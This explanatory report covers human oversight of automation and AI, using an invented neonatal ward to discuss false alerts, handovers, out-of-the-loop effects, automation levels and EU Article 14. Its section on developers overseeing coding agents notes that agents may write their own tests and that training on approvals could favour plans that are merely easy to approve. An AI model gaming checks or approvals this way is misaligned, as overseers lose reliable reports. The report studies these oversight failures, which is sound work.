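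Researchers disagree about when people should get the system's reasons. According to the National Academies, Endsley and others argue that real-time transparency will become more important with systems that learn, because what operators learned in training will go out of date. Christopher Miller (not Tim Miller, who proposed evaluative AI) argues that people in demanding military work will be too busy to review an AI system's reasoning. He would provide transparency beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings.

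The National Academies leave the question open, and the experiments on displayed reasoning don't settle it, since showing reasons sped up students but slowed down ship navigators. Both sides are probably right about different information. Nobody can tell a nurse in advance that tonight's temperature reading will be six hours old, so the system has to show that at the time. Training can cover how the system generally weighs temperature against heart rate, provided that the nurse is briefed again whenever an update changes it.

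### When most alerts are false

Suppose that a baby has an infection in 1% of the system's assessments. The system sends an alert for 90% of the infected babies (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of the others (its specificity). In 1,000 assessments:

| | Infection | No infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No alert | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

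The chance that an alert is true is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083,

or about 8%. Only one alert in 12 is true, even though the system is right 90% of the time, because there are so many more babies without an infection.

A nurse who dismissed every alert would be right 11 times out of 12 but would ignore nine of the ten infections. Even so, a nurse who gets 12 alerts could easily conclude that they are worthless, because there is about a 35% chance that none of them is true ((11/12)¹² ≈ 0.35).

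The alerts may still be worth answering. If each check takes five minutes, the 108 checks take nine hours, or one hour for each infection found. Many wards would accept that, but the nurse spends those hours away from other babies and is interrupted 99 times without finding an infection.

Raising the sensitivity to 99% would increase the share of true alerts to only 9%, while raising the specificity to 99% would increase it to 48%. The easiest way to raise specificity is to set a higher threshold, but this makes the system miss more infections. Klein, Woods and colleagues warn that rigid thresholds ignore context and so tend to trigger alarms too early or too late. Comparing each baby with its own normal readings may remove some false alerts without missing more infections.

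A second check also helps a great deal. Suppose the nurse examines the baby in a way that is as accurate as the system and independent of its data. If the examination also suggests infection, the chance of one rises from 8% to 45%. If it doesn't, the chance falls back to 1%. The alert should therefore tell the nurse what to check, as in this example:

> Cot 3: Pauses in breathing have risen from 1 to 5 an hour since 02:00. About 1 in 12 alerts like this turns out to be an infection. The last temperature was taken 6 hours ago. Take the temperature now and check colour and feeding. No doctor has seen this alert.

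The nurse can read this message in a few seconds and learn what changed, how seriously to take it, what is missing, what to do and who else knows. The full list of readings and reasons can stay one tap away. At 8%, the message justifies an examination, but "start antibiotics" would be far too assertive.

### Handing over to a person

Sometimes a system has to hand over a task it has been doing. Klein, Woods and colleagues describe automation that invisibly compensates for ice on an aircraft's wings, so the crew may not notice the trouble until the automation is almost at its limit. They then take over late and unprepared, and the aircraft may lurch.

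The same thing could happen with software that adjusts a baby's oxygen supply. (This example is invented.) The baby's blood oxygen looks normal all night because the software keeps increasing the supply. At 04:00 the supply reaches the highest level that the software may use, and the nurse suddenly has a very sick baby. The display should have shown how hard the software was working, for example "supply up from 30% to 50% in three hours", long before the handover. When the handover comes, it should cover four things:

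| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| State | Blood oxygen 88% and falling; supply at 60%, the software's limit |
| What the system has tried | Five increases since 01:00, each of which helped for less time than the one before |
| What is uncertain | The cause is unknown; the sensor on the foot may be loose |
| Time left | About six minutes until blood oxygen falls below 85% |

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) tests how well one AI agent continues another's work. It uses a structured format that also lists commitments and remaining work, which on the ward might include a blood test due at 04:30. The time left should come first on the screen so that the nurse can judge whether there is time to read the rest.

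The best evidence for standard handover content comes from handovers between people. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals had significantly fewer medical errors after introducing standard formats such as I-PASS. In the paper's own study, people worked on a task under time pressure and with interruptions, then wrote a report for a successor. Software combined each report with the system's log. Across 13 cases, the combined version preserved more useful information than either source alone and contained much less misinformation than a summary that a language model wrote directly from the same material.

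The people's reports included advice about strategy that was not in any log. Bishop and colleagues estimated how much work each report would save, but nobody took over the task. Their results support building the handover from logs, adding what staff know, and labelling each fact with its source.

Some evidence about the other contents comes from studies of AI agents. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), coding agents took over interrupted tasks. The median number of steps was 21% to 49% lower when the new agent had summary notes than when it had only the code. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how doubt disappears in a handover. A search may leave it unclear whether the answer depends on one weak source, but the search agent usually passes only the query, the results and the answer to the next component. Similarly, a nurse who receives only "oxygen supply at limit" would not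 learn that the sensor may be loose.

Research on automated cars gives the best idea of how much time people need to take over from automation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on drivers who take back control in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. An earlier analysis they cite found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a system designed for the average driver will leave them too little time.

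A quick takeover is poor evidence that the operator is informed. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), Liang and colleagues count a takeover as complete when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, which can happen before the driver understands the situation. Drivers with better awareness looked up and switched modes sooner, but awareness added little to the explanation of takeover time.

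For this reason, Liang and colleagues recommend adding a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

In the studies compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the recommended budgets left another 6 seconds. Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds in total, which some researchers consider too short. Warning drivers too early also causes problems, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake the takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it.

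These figures don't apply to a nurse, who may have to cross the ward first, but the method does. The team can time nurses in a simulator from the handover message to their first correct action, and set a warning time that is long enough for the slower nurses. If most nurses take four minutes and one in twenty takes more than nine, a six-minute warning is too short. The software would have to hand over earlier, at a lower oxygen supply, and show the rising trend so the nurse can see why.

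The test should also check what the nurse understood. A minute after the handover, the testers can freeze the simulation and ask the nurse what state the baby is in, what the software tried, what is uncertain and how much time is left. They should count how many nurses waste time repeating something the software has already tried.

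## Deciding how much to automate when someone must stay informed

When software has adjusted a baby's oxygen supply all night and a nurse has to take over at 04:00, a good handover message helps. A nurse who had been making the adjustments all along would not need one, so the design team has to decide how much of the job to automate before it designs the handover.

### Why people who only watch lose track

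People who watch automation instead of doing the work lose awareness and readiness. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. They are slower to notice that the automation has failed, and then slower to work out what is happening.

One cause is poor feedback. A nurse who raises the oxygen by hand sees how much each increase helps, and would notice that the third did less than the first. When the software raises it, the nurse sees only a normal blood oxygen reading. Feedback can also be too subtle. Slides from Endsley's company, SA Technologies, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, where the crew may have confused two autopilot modes and entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees.

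Vigilance also lapses, because people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. Complacency is slightly different in that the nurse could keep watching but checks less often because the software has always been right. Dekker and Hollnagel object that complacency is only a label, but a tester can avoid this problem by counting how often the nurse checks.

The remaining cause is passive processing. A nurse who only watches can look at the readings without working out what they mean, which they would have to do to choose the oxygen level themselves.

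Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the problem in 1995 with a navigation task in which people chose routes with help from an expert system, an early kind of AI. The automation ranged from none to full. At the levels in between, the system only advised, acted if the person agreed, or acted unless the person objected. The expert system then failed, and people had to decide for themselves.

In Endsley and Kiris's study, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. People who kept some control over the decisions lost less awareness than those under full automation. Participants could still report the basic facts, but they understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause, because people who had stopped looking would probably have missed the facts too.

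That conclusion matters to designers because a louder alarm can regain the attention of a nurse who has stopped looking, but does little for one who is looking without thinking. But the conclusion is based on one laboratory task, and slower decisions are not always worse.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

More automation improves routine work but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. Christopher Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

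Researchers usually divide automation into four stages. On the ward, software could collect a baby's readings, combine them into an estimate of infection risk, recommend a treatment, or give it. A system counts as more automated if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two amounts of automation. They ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated, then correlated that ranking with the results. A correlation of 1 means the outcome always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

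| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | 0.51 |
| Performance after taking over from failed automation | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

The losses seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. This fits the lumberjack effect, but the experimental results were not all consistent. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber found higher awareness and lower workload when the computer chose among the options. People recovered worse from failures when the computer had also carried out the actions, which suggests that the losses begin at that later stage.

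Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the pattern applies to complex work. Of the 18 experiments, 14 used only students, and another gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own study, licensed nuclear power plant operators used four levels of automated procedures in a full-scale simulator. With more automation, the operators' awareness rose substantially, and their routine performance and workload did not change.

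Across these five studies, routine performance rose with automation in one, fell in another and showed no trend in three. These results seriously challenge the claim that automation improves routine performance. They challenge much more weakly the claim that it makes taking over after a failure harder, because only the study of air traffic controllers has a result for takeover after a complete failure, and that result showed no trend. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment gives a reason for caution, since wrong commands harmed pilots' performance more than wrong information about the ice did.

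Jamieson and Skraaning also report that practitioners have found levels of automation hard to use. Several airlines gave up rigid definitions of the levels because pilots switch parts of the autopilot on and off in many combinations, which don't fall into a single order from least to most automated. At a workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody said yes.

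Their paper was part of an exchange that began with Kaber's own doubts about the concept. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of those doubts. But a better model would still need data on how experts perform when automation they rely on fails. Until those data exist, a design team should treat the trade-off as a warning and test it with its own operators in a scenario where the automation stops working.

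### Endsley's conundrum and the ironies of AI

Endsley believes that as a system becomes more automated and more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what they need to know and less able to take over. She calls this the automation conundrum and restates it in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). It is her summary of about 30 years of research, not a measured law, and the nuclear operators seem to be an exception to the claim about what overseers know.

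The title refers to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. Bainbridge pointed out that automation makes the remaining human work harder and more important, while the operator's skills fade from lack of use. Endsley adds five ironies for AI:

1. AI is still not very intelligent.
2. The more intelligent and adaptive it is, the harder it is to understand.
3. The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its faults.
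4. The more intelligent and obscure it is, the harder it is to know its limits and biases, and when to use it.
5. The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge whether to trust it.

The first is out of date, because it is no longer reasonable to say, as Endsley did, that generative AI only mimics intelligence and does not really solve new problems. The other four depend on AI getting better, so if they are right, they have become more important since 2023.

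Some evidence supports the third, mostly from driving. Endsley cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 21% reported relying on it too much. These figures are self-reported. Endsley suggests that drivers' awareness becomes more variable, since they can look around more at some moments and pay less attention at others, without knowing which they are doing.

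A review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), found that drivers who turned to other tasks were less aware of their situation than when driving manually. But Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on workload and on glances away from the road as mixed. How people use the attention they save probably matters as much as the automation. A nurse who no longer has to adjust a baby's oxygen might watch that baby more closely or might be looking after three other babies.

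The fifth irony is supported mostly by argument. People judge information partly by its source, its age and whether it conflicts with other information, and a fluent paragraph can hide all three. For example, "The baby is stable" reads the same whether the last temperature was taken six minutes or six hours ago.

### What people do when they oversee AI agents

Software developers already oversee AI agents as part of their daily work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports four forms of oversight, based on interviews with 17 of these developers in July and August 2025.

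| Form of oversight | Example |
|---|---|
| Control in advance | Listing files that the agent must never delete |
| Planning together | Agreeing on a design and dividing the task into small pieces |
| Monitoring in real time | Reading the agent's log and stopping it if it goes wrong |
| Review afterwards | Reading the changed code and running tests |

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was partly because the developers gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly. Developers who caught a problem midway often found it hard to correct. One said that redirecting the agent didn't work, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

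Reviewing the finished code was difficult too, because developers knew it less well than code they had written. One developer spent a long time on a font size change. Each time an agent fixed something, developers felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed other parts.

They dealt with this by taking shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did.
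- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when their answers agreed, although two agents can easily make the same mistake.

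Several developers pointed out that relying on tests is reasonable if the tests are good. But tests check only what somebody thought to test, and the agent may have written them. An operator who accepts an agent's summary of a patient's notes because it passed every automatic check may likewise miss errors that the checks don't cover.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can read. Their study relied on what developers said they do and did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Of the 17 developers, 12 worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers were experienced, heavy users of agents, so other people may find oversight harder.

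Agents can now take on longer tasks, which makes monitoring more necessary. A common benchmark reports how long a person would need for tasks that an agent completes in half of its attempts. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn that a result of eight hours does not mean that anyone can safely leave the agent alone for eight hours.

### Does overseeing wear people down?

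Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that good oversight takes attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the work, and that extended use of automation weakens all three. An overseer who spends the day approving an agent's requests would therefore become worse at judging them.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies may treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train it on them. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour plans that are easy to approve, and those plans will make people even more likely to stop checking.

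Mitchell and colleagues support parts of this with studies of declining skills and overreliance among people who use AI, and with early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. They argue from these findings that overseeing agents does similar damage, and they present the feedback loop only as a possibility. The interviews with developers are not fully independent support, since Samir Passi co-wrote both papers.

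One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. A study that tested the same overseers at the start and after six months, with and without the agent, would be much better evidence than anything now available.

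### Choosing what to leave to the person

How often the automation fails makes a large difference to the choice. Suppose that fully automatic oxygen control prevents 2 units of harm on every shift when it works, compared with software that only advises the nurse. On a shift when it fails, the unprepared nurse makes things worse by 300 units. If *p* is the share of shifts with a failure, full automation does less harm overall when

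2(1 − *p*) > 300*p*,

which means fewer than one failure in 151 shifts.

Suppose the supplier improves the software from one failure in 151 shifts to one in 301. If Endsley's conundrum holds, the nurses will also be less prepared for a failure. If each failure now does 600 units of extra harm, the improvement gains nothing. At that rate, a nurse who works 200 shifts a year has about an even chance of seeing no failures in a year, so experience on the ward will not provide enough practice.

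The team has several ways to keep the nurse involved.

| Choice | Example on the ward | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automate the information and leave the decision | The software shows that oxygen needs are rising, and the nurse sets the supply | Measured, mostly with students, with some conflicting results |
| Have the person decide first | The nurse records a view before seeing the infection estimate | Measured in short tasks; argued for long-term use |
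| Schedule regular manual work | The nurse controls the oxygen for part of some shifts | Argued, from evidence that unused skills fade |
| Set limits beforehand and review afterwards | The software may adjust oxygen only within a range, and staff review its record each morning | Interviews show that developers work this way, not that it catches enough errors |

Leaving the decision to the nurse has the most support. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while pilots made the decisions, and the pilots responded faster to a monitoring task than under full automation. But this gives up the benefits of automation where software is better or faster, as it may be at making small oxygen adjustments every minute.

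Deciding before seeing the software's answer prevents the nurse from anchoring on it. But this takes time, people may dislike it, and it can lead experts to ignore good advice, as it did with the radiologists who formed their own opinions before seeing the AI's. It suits the infection diagnosis better than oxygen control, which involves too many decisions for the nurse to make each one first.

Manual work makes results worse if the software is better at the job. Suppose the software keeps the baby's blood oxygen in the right range 90% of the time and a nurse manages 70%. An hour of manual control in each 12-hour shift would lower the total to about 88%. A hospital might reasonably refuse to accept that for a fragile baby and have nurses practise in a simulator instead.

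Supervision without real-time intervention is the most realistic choice when an agent works faster than anyone can follow. It is safe only if the agent can't do serious harm before the review. A discharge letter drafted by an agent can wait for a doctor to read it, but a review the next morning is too late to stop a wrong dose given at midnight. The agent should therefore need approval before doing anything that staff can't undo.

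Ben Green, a critic of policies that rely on human oversight, would move much of the responsibility from individuals to institutions. As *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes his proposal, an institution would have to justify and evaluate a system before using it, and the plan would then go through democratic review. This might stop a hospital from buying a system that no nurse could realistically oversee, though it would not help a nurse on duty at 04:00.

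Whatever the team chooses, it needs a way to find out whether people are still checking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors and counting how many the overseer catches. On a ward, the errors should go into simulated or past cases, since a planted error could harm a real baby. As with freeze questions, a few dozen answers give only a rough score. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such checks are a form of workplace surveillance, so a hospital should use the results to arrange breaks and training, not to rank its staff.

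### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must provide the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it do five things. The second and third columns below apply them to the ward.

| The overseer must be able to | What a display can contribute | What else it takes |
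|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Missing readings; "no results for babies this small" | Training, and enough time to look |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | How often similar alerts were wrong | Practice with cases in which the system is wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | What the estimate covers, and a way to try other readings | A test of whether nurses can predict the system |
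| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An override that takes one step | Authority to use it, and the skill to work without the system |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | A stop button | Noticing the problem in time, and being ready to take over |

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as some recruitment systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The infection-alert system would probably count as a medical device, so the later date would apply. Most high-risk systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

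Suppliers also lack detailed standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that the EU's AI Office had published no specific guidance on agents as of early 2026. They argue that any standard for Article 14 will have to deal with agents that take many steps without approval.

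The Act as a whole does not rely on displays alone, because a part outside Article 14 requires the user's organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A supplier might still argue that a good display is enough under Article 14, which says that overseers must be "enabled" to do these things, not that they must succeed. The article allows measures built into the system, measures for the user's organisation to carry out, or both.

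The evidence also suggests that displays would not be enough in practice. In the vehicle experiments, students did not catch more of the software's errors when its reasoning was on the screen. Endsley supports transparent displays but warns that people who rely on an AI system may be paying attention to something else when they need to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues add that explanations only work if people still have the attention and judgement to use them.

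Awareness of overreliance is probably the hardest of the five to provide through a display. If a supplier put "Do not rely on this estimate alone" under every alert, nurses would soon stop reading it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on suppliers, does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause overreliance, and would make this duty difficult to enforce. A hospital could at least test in a simulator whether nurses reject wrong advice, which is better evidence than a signed training form.

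The stop button is much easier to provide, but Zhu and Cai point out that a takeover button does not prove that anyone has effective control. If a nurse stops the oxygen software, the supply must not drop to zero. The equipment could hold the oxygen at its last level and sound an alarm, but that level would be right for only a few minutes. After that, the baby's safety depends on whether a nurse is free to come to the cot and still knows how to adjust the oxygen by hand.
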